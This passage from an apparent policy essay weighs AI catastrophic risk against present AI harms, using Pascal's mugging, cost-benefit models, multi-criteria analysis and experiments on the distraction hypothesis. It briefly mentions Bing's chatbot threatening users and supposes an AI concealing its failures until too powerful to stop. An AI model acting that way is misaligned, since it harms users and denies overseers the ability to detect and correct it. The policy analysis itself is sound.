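Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger have a heavier burden of proof than those who warn of it. This is compatible with Thorstad's view that a claim as strong as catastrophic power-seeking needs an equally strong argument before anyone should believe it, because Price is asking what would justify ignoring the claim. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will ever seize power should not believe that it will, but that chance is still far too high to ignore.

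The principle is less useful for deciding how much to spend. It shows that a danger deserves investigation, but not that any particular remedy works or is worth adopting. Acting on a false alarm can also kill people, for example if a ban on advanced AI delays a cancer drug by five years. A government could reasonably require little evidence of a danger to fund research into it, and much more to ban the technology.

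### Pascal's mugging

A critic may worry that Price's principle has no stopping point. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for the £100 in your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you £1,000 trillion tomorrow. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true. The expected repayment is £1,000, so if you maximize expected value, you should hand over the money. If you think the chance is even lower, the stranger can promise more. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above a certain but modest one.

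Price answers that we should rely on experts to tell us which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The second point holds for the overall danger but not for what a single donor can do about it. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional, a $1,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 100 billion, which is as small as the probabilities many people associate with Pascal's mugging.

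The two cases still differ, because a million people who each give $1,000 together reduce the risk by the full 1 in 100,000, whereas a million people who hand over their wallets will almost certainly lose their money. It therefore makes more sense to judge the whole programme than each donation. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth 80,000 lives, and few people would call a safety programme with that benefit fanatical. The charge of fanaticism is more convincing when the case depends on a trillion trillion future lives, because almost any probability multiplied by such a number will outweigh everything else.

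We could avoid fanaticism by ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But then whether we ignore a danger depends on how we divide it up. If a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and could happen in a hundred equally likely ways, each way has a chance of 1 in 10 million. Someone who considers them separately would ignore them all.

It is also hard to say where expected value stops being a reasonable guide. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 99% chance of saving ten. Most people would take the chance. Now suppose the offer repeats, each time multiplying the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. No single step looks foolish, but after a thousand steps you have given up a certain rescue for a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of saving anyone. To avoid that result, you have to reject one of the steps, and it isn't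 obvious which.

A more promising reply is that the size of an offer can be a reason to doubt it. A stranger who offers ten times as much is less believable, and if the probability that the offer is real falls at least tenfold, its expected value doesn't rise. This reply doesn't justify dismissing AI risk, because the experts who warn about it take the number of people at stake from the world's population rather than choosing it to win an argument. But it does give us a reason to be more sceptical of forecasts about space settlement than of forecasts about people who are already alive.

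### Should governments wait for more evidence?

Many politicians and researchers want better evidence before governments regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

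In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies control much of the information and need not publish it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can train a language model not to insult a group of people and check that it has stopped, but the subtler associations that remain are harder to detect.

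The demand for evidence can delay action on present harms as well as distant ones. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser at Stanford, who said there had not been "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Someone who wants action on algorithmic bias should be wary of citing a lack of evidence as an argument against work on catastrophic risk.

Casper and colleagues compare such calls for more research with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, which used doubts about the science to delay regulation for decades. They also note that five of Bommasani's co-authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. These points are a good reason to check who benefits from delay, but they don't show that the danger is real. The warnings about tobacco and climate change turned out to be right, so a fair test would also include false alarms,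 such as the fear that a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth.

Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

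An invented example shows when it is better to wait. Suppose a rule would cost £100 million and has a 10% chance of preventing £2 billion of harm. Adopting it now has an expected net benefit of £100 million. If the government waits a year and learns for certain whether the danger is real, the expected net benefit rises to £190 million, because the government pays for the rule only if it is needed. If the delay also halves the harm the rule can prevent, the expected net benefit is £90 million, slightly less than from acting now. If the harm is halved and the government learns nothing that year because nobody has to report anything, adopting the rule after the delay has an expected net benefit of zero.

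Casper and colleagues probably understate the cost of process rules. They call the extra paperwork from a registration requirement "practically negligible" next to the risks, but give no estimate. Independent risk assessments could be expensive for a small developer. The value of reports also depends on how well authorities can check them, as the Dutch tax authority's unreported RAM tool showed.

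Process rules can help least with a disaster that gives no warning. *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded, and each safe return made the next launch look safer. Reports of smaller failures are the best substitute for direct evidence, and airlines and nuclear operators have learned much from them. But if an AI system could hide its failures until it was too powerful to stop, there might be no small failures to report. A government that takes this possibility seriously has to decide on limits before it has the evidence Newsom asked for.

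## What does cost-benefit analysis say about the balance?

Standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more than governments do now on preventing AI catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to people not yet born. It gives no general reason to spend less on present harms, since any programme whose benefits exceed its costs is justified under it. The right split of money between two programmes depends mostly on how much harm each would prevent, which for catastrophes is largely a guess.

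Analysts estimate what a policy would change, convert each change into money, discount the later ones and compare the total with the policy's cost. For most safety policies, the largest item in that total is the monetary value of the deaths they prevent.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money that governments assign to each death averted when they judge safety measures. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is a price for small changes in risk, and it does not imply that a particular person would accept death for $10 million.

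Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death either by asking them or by observing their choices. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages employers pay for dangerous jobs. European agencies more often use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. The figure rises with prices and real incomes.

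Air pollution rules show how much can depend on this number. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected one standard for fine particles to avert at least 2,000 deaths in 2032, with costs that year of about $590 million and benefits of more than $22 billion. But in January 2026 the agency announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident in its models. Robinson objects in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving out uncertain benefits gives the false impression that they are zero. A government makes the same mistake if it leaves catastrophic risk out of its calculations because the estimates are poor.

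### How much would a selfish society spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on prevention and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of some years, AI causes extinction with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which has a discounted value of V. The person therefore chooses x to maximise

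u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × V

where u(c) is the welfare they get from consumption. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does equal good whichever way they use it:

u′(c) = −p′(x) × V

The left side is the welfare from consuming one more dollar. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that dollar on prevention, multiplied by the value of survival.

Now let e be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so that e = −p′(x) × x / p(x). If we multiply both sides of the equation by x and divide them by u′(c) × c, we get

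x / c = e × p(x) × V / (u′(c) × c)

If s is the share of income that goes to prevention, then x is sy and c is (1 − s)y. The left side becomes s/(1 − s), and the condition is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over the next two decades and 0.01 as a low figure for effectiveness, which means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The result is

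0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or roughly 1.8% of GDP.

The condition holds only at the best level of spending, so the 0.01 has to describe the effect of the last dollar of a large programme. Jones's full model therefore uses a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

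That is almost nine times the rough figure, mainly because of a different guess about effectiveness. At the baseline optimum, e is 0.275 instead of 0.01. The table shows the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
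| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Every row except the last gives future generations a value of zero, so people pay for prevention only because they want to stay alive themselves. The last row also counts as many future people as are alive today, and even this modest concern for them nearly doubles the spending.

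Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP, again with no weight on future generations. The best level was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Jones gives an approximate test for whether even the first dollar does too little good to be worth spending. The test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, society should spend nothing. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

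Under Jones's other assumptions, then, a risk below roughly 0.3% would justify no spending, but this result depends on the shape of the curve. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% or less, so someone who trusts them more than expert surveys could cite the result as a case for doing nothing. On Jones's baseline curve, however, the first $1 billion would remove only about 0.001% of the total risk. Greaves and MacAskill's guess of 1% is about 900 times as high. If the first projects are anywhere near that effective, they are worth paying for even when the risk is very low.

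In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large number with a different method. They estimate that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk, even if it were as low as Yann LeCun thinks. But they compare a risky transition to transformative AI with a perfectly safe one, so the 10% is the value of complete safety. It is too high as a budget for research that might remove only part of the danger.

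Jones uses the COVID-19 pandemic to check whether such sums are absurd. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected. That shows a rich country can bear a cost of this size, though Jones admits there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but conceded that the exact figure is unknown.

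### An ordinary test for extraordinary disasters

Shulman and Thornley use a much simpler calculation. They take the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution and apply it to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people.

They use Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, which is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an average American has a 1.03% chance of dying in one within ten years. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

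Dividing a century's risk evenly among its decades is crude, and Shulman and Thornley concede that the danger may be lower in this decade than in later ones. Their test doesn't depend much on the 1%, however. It depends on how far a set of precautions would lower the risk. They propose better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect all this to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States follows in four steps:

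1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which is five-ninths of 0.1.
2. Among 330 million people, that averts about 181,500 deaths in expectation.
3. At $7 million per death, the bottom of the official range in 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefits come after ten years and officials discount them at 7% a year, they are worth $646 billion today.

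So the benefits exceed the costs even at a high discount rate and a low value of life. About 80% of the benefits, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per death and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Hardly any of the money would go to AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in items they list, nearly $300 billion is for pandemic measures and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures can also pass the cost-benefit test without any estimate for unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost each year.

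AI safety has no such record, so its share of the package has to pass the cost-benefit test on its own. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a low threshold, but nobody could tell from the results whether the spending had met it.

### Why longtermist arguments "overshoot"

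Like longtermists, Shulman and Thornley want governments to do more about catastrophes, but they think the argument from the number of future lives would justify too much spending. If 100 trillion people are still to come and each of their lives is worth $10 million, the argument implies that a government should pay $1 trillion to lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

Such a government would run out of cheap precautions and move on to painful ones. It might pay scientists to stay away from even slightly risky technology, or build underground colonies whose residents are trained to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what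 citizens would pay for their own safety.

They also argue that stopping at that point would give up little long-term safety. The best ways to prevent extinction already pass the ordinary test, and later measures add less because they overlap with earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

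Jones's model also shows diminishing returns. Counting one future generation raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. This is weak confirmation, because Jones built diminishing returns into the model, and Shulman and Thornley invented their pathogen example. If a few very expensive measures worked much better than the cheap ones, stopping at the cheap ones could leave a lot of avoidable risk.

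Shulman and Thornley would fund survival shelters, which mainly benefit the distant future, only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters, and longtermists could try to persuade people to give more.

Ord disputes the charge of overshooting in the online discussion of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He argues, much as Parfit did, that someone can value all generations equally and still limit the sacrifices a government may demand. He adds that politicians may lead voters to new views, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley agrees that such versions of longtermism needn't overshoot, but replies that they include no rule for deciding how much risk reduction $1 billion has to buy. A treasury needs such a rule and can get one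 from willingness to pay.

### A comparison with invented numbers

None of these calculations weighs a catastrophe against a present harm such as a biased benefits system, although the method can do that. All the figures in the following comparison are invented.

Programme A is certain to prevent 20,000 wrongful refusals of benefits. Officials value preventing each one at $100,000, which covers the lost money and its consequences. Programme B costs the same and lowers the chance of an AI disaster that would kill a million people. Officials value each death at $10 million.

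Value of A = 20,000 × $100,000 = $2 billion

Loss in the disaster = 1 million × $10 million = $10 trillion

The programmes do equal good if B lowers the chance of the disaster by $2 billion / $10 trillion, which is 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. If B does better than that, it is the better use of the money. Other assumptions move the break-even point:

| Assumptions | Reduction B must achieve, in percentage points |
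|---|---|
| As above | 0.02 |
| The disaster would come 30 years later, discounted at 3% a year | about 0.05 |
| Each refusal counts triple | 0.06 |
| Both changes together | about 0.15 |

The delay matters because a 3% discount rate gives deaths 30 years from now 41% of the weight of deaths today. Officials might give the refusals three times their usual weight because they affect poor families, or because discrimination by the state is wrong as well as harmful.

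If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, B has to remove 2% of that risk to break even in the first row and about 15% in the last. Supporters of either programme can therefore see what they have to believe about B's effect on the risk. HM Treasury asks British officials to calculate such break-even points, which it calls switching values, for the key assumptions in any large proposal.

The comparison also makes the exchange rate between harms explicit. If a wrongful refusal is valued at $100,000 and a death at $10 million, a hundred wrongful refusals count as much as one death. Real cases give only rough guidance on whether that ratio is right. The Dutch government's awards to benefits victims after a full assessment averaged about €40,400, but it has budgeted around €260,000 per recognised victim for the whole recovery operation. Using the second figure instead of the first would make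 A look more than six times as valuable.

All the changes in the table together move the break-even point by a factor of about seven, while the two guesses about the first $1 billion of AI safety spending differ by a factor of 900. The choice of discount rate and the extra weight given to injustice may therefore affect the result much less than the people who argue about them think.

### Guesses, averages and missing victims

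Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They consider every world that fits our present evidence, weighted by likelihood, and claim that the precautions would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it restates their guess without giving evidence for it. Ord notes that officials usually disapprove of speculative estimates when a large sum depends on them.

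Thornley answers that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But estimates from people who propose projects are often biased, so HM Treasury tells officials to correct for optimism by raising expected costs and lowering expected benefits. If the precautions achieved only a fifth of the 0.1 points, their benefits would be $129 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the package would just pass after the same cut.

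Ord's more technical objection is that the calculation tests the whole package at once. If the first $200 billion achieved 90% of the reduction and the second $200 billion achieved the rest, the first half would yield $581 billion in benefits and the second only $65 billion. The package as a whole would pass, but the government should buy only the first half. A package that fails as a whole may also contain a cheap part that is well worth buying. Comparing work on bias with work on catastrophes therefore requires knowing the effect of the next dollar in each field, and average figures can badly mislead about that.

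A national calculation also leaves out most of the people who would die. Shulman and Thornley count only American deaths, which are less than 4% of the five billion in their definition. A smaller country's calculation would leave out even more. Ord estimates that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and values a life at about a fifth as much, roughly £2 million. The same package would therefore bring Britain about a twenty-fifth of the benefit and fail a cost-benefit test badly. Thornley suggests that several countries could share the cost, but Ord replies that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

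Britain can still justify cheaper measures when acting alone. The AI Security Institute's £66 million budget for 2025/26 equals the value of 33 British lives, using Ord's figure for the official value of a life. If a global catastrophe would kill five-ninths of Britain's population, the institute's benefits would match its budget if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 1.2 million, before any discounting. The benefits of its work on fraud and cyber-attacks would be additional.

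The value of a statistical life is also harder to apply to extinction, because researchers measure it from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year and more than many people could pay. Jones partly deals with this by making each remaining dollar of consumption more valuable as people give up more. The problem is smaller for Shulman and Thornley, who value a risk reduction of only 5.5 in 10,000.

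### Can a right have a price?

Cost-benefit analysis has trouble with discrimination because part of the harm is an insult to someone's standing as an equal. American officials have tried to put a dollar value on such harms. In 2010 the Department of Justice supported rules on wheelchair access by pointing to what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for that access. The department found that the benefits would exceed the costs if each of these people would pay even a few pennies. Two years later it justified a rule against prison rape partly by estimating what Americans would pay to prevent rape.

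These calculations helped to protect people, but they make a prisoner's safety depend partly on how much strangers would pay for it. If most citizens disliked a minority, they would pay little to see it treated fairly, so the measured benefit of ending discrimination would be smallest where discrimination was worst. Shulman and Thornley would fund shelters for future generations on the same basis, which creates the same problem, because future people can't rely on the sympathy of present taxpayers any more than a disliked minority can.

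Adding up money also hides who bears the loss. A wrongful debt of $100,000 that ruins one family counts the same as a loss of $1 to each of 100,000 people, which ruins nobody. British guidance deals with this by requiring officials to describe the effects they cannot express in money and to show how a proposal affects different groups, including those that equality law protects. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* adds that a benefit-cost ratio below one doesn't automatically mean poor value, and that the department doesn't allocate funds by using these ratios to rank projects with different objectives. A British official could therefore use the comparison between A and B as evidence, but shouldn't base the decision on it alone.

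Opponents of regulation use cost-benefit reasoning too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain, while experts have reached no consensus that the danger exists. However, the probability of the danger can be above zero even when experts disagree about it.

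McGinnis points out that a rule that slowed AI down could also delay new medicines and other benefits, which the two arguments for spending mostly leave aside. Jones assumes that AI arrives anyway, and so counts only the consumption people give up to pay for safety. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that if AI would make people live longer, they might reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it. The case for funding safety research is therefore stronger than the case for slowing AI, even for someone who accepts every risk estimate above.

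A government that can't value a policy's benefits can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours this method for catastrophic risks. It would help a government choose between two ways of lowering the risk by 0.1 points. But it can't show whether to spend the money on that or on reducing wrongful benefit refusals, because someone has to set both goals first.

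### Scoring instead of pricing

Multi-criteria decision analysis allows people to compare options without converting everything into money. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) sets out a light version of the method:

1. Experts and people with a stake in the decision agree on criteria, none of which should directly determine another.
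2. On each criterion, they give the best option 100 points and the worst 0, and place the others in between.
3. They weight each criterion by how much the gap between the best and worst options matters. This is called swing weighting.
4. They multiply the scores by the weights and add them up.
5. They change the disputed weights to see whether the ranking changes.

In the third step, the weight given to a consideration should depend partly on how much the options differ on it. Someone buying a family car may care most about safety, but if all the cars on offer are equally safe, safety should have hardly any weight in the choice.

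The scores below are also invented. They are for a programme that audits benefits systems, one that works to prevent AI catastrophes, and one that makes companies report serious incidents involving any kind of AI.

| Programme | Expected deaths averted | Protection of individual rights | How soon results are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits audits | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Catastrophe prevention | 100 | 0 | 0 |
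| Incident reporting | 50 | 40 | 70 |

If expected deaths get 50% of the weight and the other two criteria 25% each, incident reporting scores highest with 52.5 points, narrowly ahead of the other options at 50 each. If deaths get 60% and the others 20% each, catastrophe prevention scores highest with 60. If deaths get 40% and the others 30% each, the audits score highest, also with 60. Moving the weight on deaths by ten percentage points therefore changes the winner, and reasonable people could differ by more than that. In the government's own example, the top two options also change places when the weight of one criterion rises from 50% to 60%.

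This sensitivity is useful when it helps a group see what its members disagree about. A ministry might find that everyone accepts the scores and disagrees only about how much weight to give individual rights, which is a question for politicians rather than technical experts. The method also lets analysts include dignity without estimating what strangers would pay for it.

Its main weakness is that the scores hide how large the effects are. The best programme for averting deaths gets 100 points whether it averts 20 deaths or 20,000. The weights are supposed to correct for this, but participants have to notice the difference and raise the weight on deaths enough. Cost-benefit analysis makes the correction automatically, because it values averting a thousand times as many deaths at a thousand times as much money. The result also depends on who takes part, since security officials would probably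 choose different weights from welfare lawyers.

British officials may use multi-criteria decision analysis only to narrow a long list of options, and must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. This restriction doesn't apply to charities and research councils, and the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* presents the technique as suitable for any context. Charities and councils would still need to estimate how many deaths each programme averts before they could fill in the first column.

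## Does work on one horizon help or hinder work on the other?

Reading about existential risk from AI doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms. It is harder to say whether such warnings reduce the money, staff or legislation devoted to present harms, because nobody can observe what donors and governments would have done without them. Some measures would reduce both kinds of harm, but others require choosing which kind to address.

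### Who thinks existential risk is a distraction?

Kate Crawford's 2016 complaint became much more common in 2023. That May, leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the editors of *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted by Price). They thought talk of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replied that good regulation has to deal with both present and future risks.

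Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, state the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but think that longtermists receive far too much money and political influence. They accept that work on each horizon could in theory inform the other. In practice, they argue, longtermist calculations let the risk of extinction outweigh any present harm. This fairly describes strong longtermism, but not a government that applies an ordinary cost-benefit test to people already alive.

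Loi and colleagues also think the focus on superintelligence suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. But a rule against chatbots that manipulate users' emotions could cost a company money this year.

Ethan Mollick makes a milder complaint. He told Mills in November 2026 that of course we should worry about the apocalypse, but he fears that panic about extinction will leave no room to discuss anything else. He would like governments to work out how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Ball (2026) is blunter in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that many on the American left dismiss the warnings as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps companies sell a technology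 by exaggerating its power, but thinks the dangers are real.

Of these critics, *Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, while AlgorithmWatch and Mollick mainly want more attention for other AI issues.

### What could it crowd out?

The usual argument for the distraction hypothesis is that attention is limited. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so one dramatic topic can take over a public debate. This is plausible, but warnings about extinction could draw attention away from stories about taxes or football rather than from other AI harms. They could also make people more curious about AI in general, which would bring more attention to bias.

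Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, ten of them about extinction. If the number about extinction rises to 30 and the total stays the same, articles about other harms fall from 90 to 70. But if the total also grows, to 150, articles about other harms rise from 90 to 120, even though their share falls from 90% to 80%. In that case, critics could correctly cite the lower share and their opponents the higher number.

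The distraction hypothesis also combines at least four claims. Warnings about extinction might make the public worry less about present harms, lead the media to cover them less, reduce the money spent on them, or leave legislators and officials less time for them. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, a foundation that spends more of its budget on extinction risk has less left for work on bias, even if the public worries about both.

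### What headlines do to public concern

The best test of the first claim comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

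One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

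If existential headlines distract people, those who read them should give present harms lower ratings. The table shows how far they moved each rating.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
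| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect on any outcome, about three of the 69 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

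Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is too close to the threshold to dismiss the result on that basis alone. Stronger evidence against it comes from Study 3, which found a small rise on the same question with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. The unadjusted P value in Study 3 suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its data. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated only one present harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. The headlines could therefore still have had this effect in Britain or on certain harms.

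A single set of headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. People in a survey can rate every harm as serious, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in funding, expertise or regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments and this argument could both be right if voters care about bias as much as ever but officials rarely discuss it.

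### News coverage and money

Existential risk does not seem to dominate the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with the academic papers behind a large database of AI risks. The news focused more on tangible harms such as economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation. Misinformation, for example, ranked seventh in the academic papers but was more prominent in the news. The comparison can't show how much more coverage these harms would have had without the warnings about extinction.

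After those warnings spread in spring 2023, Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher than in the months before, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons were lower. After allowing for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most related topics. They were associated with slightly fewer searches for "AI ethics" and copyright, and with more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. This is weak evidence, since many other events affected searches that year.

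Groups that work on present harms also kept raising money. The table shows some of their grants from two American foundations, with each grant divided evenly over the years it covers.

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford, to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
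| MacArthur, to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, without saying over how many years. So funding for this work did not suddenly collapse. But foundations take months to approve a grant, and they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT had also raised interest in every aspect of AI, so the grants might have grown even faster without those warnings.

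Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is far more than the grants in the table, but it is evidence of distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms from AI. Open Philanthropy also funded malaria prevention and work against pandemics, which seem more likely to have lost funding to AI safety. Present harms and long-term risks compete more directly for money in a research council with a fixed budget for AI.

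Companies may neglect some present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI providers are likely to prioritize harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, because breaking the law can lead to fines or suspension. Addiction to AI and the loss of skills are also present harms but get little attention. If this explanation is right, people worried about addiction would gain more from a new law than from less talk of superintelligence. *Brainrot* leaves the question of how much such factors matter to later research.

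### Legislation and officials' time

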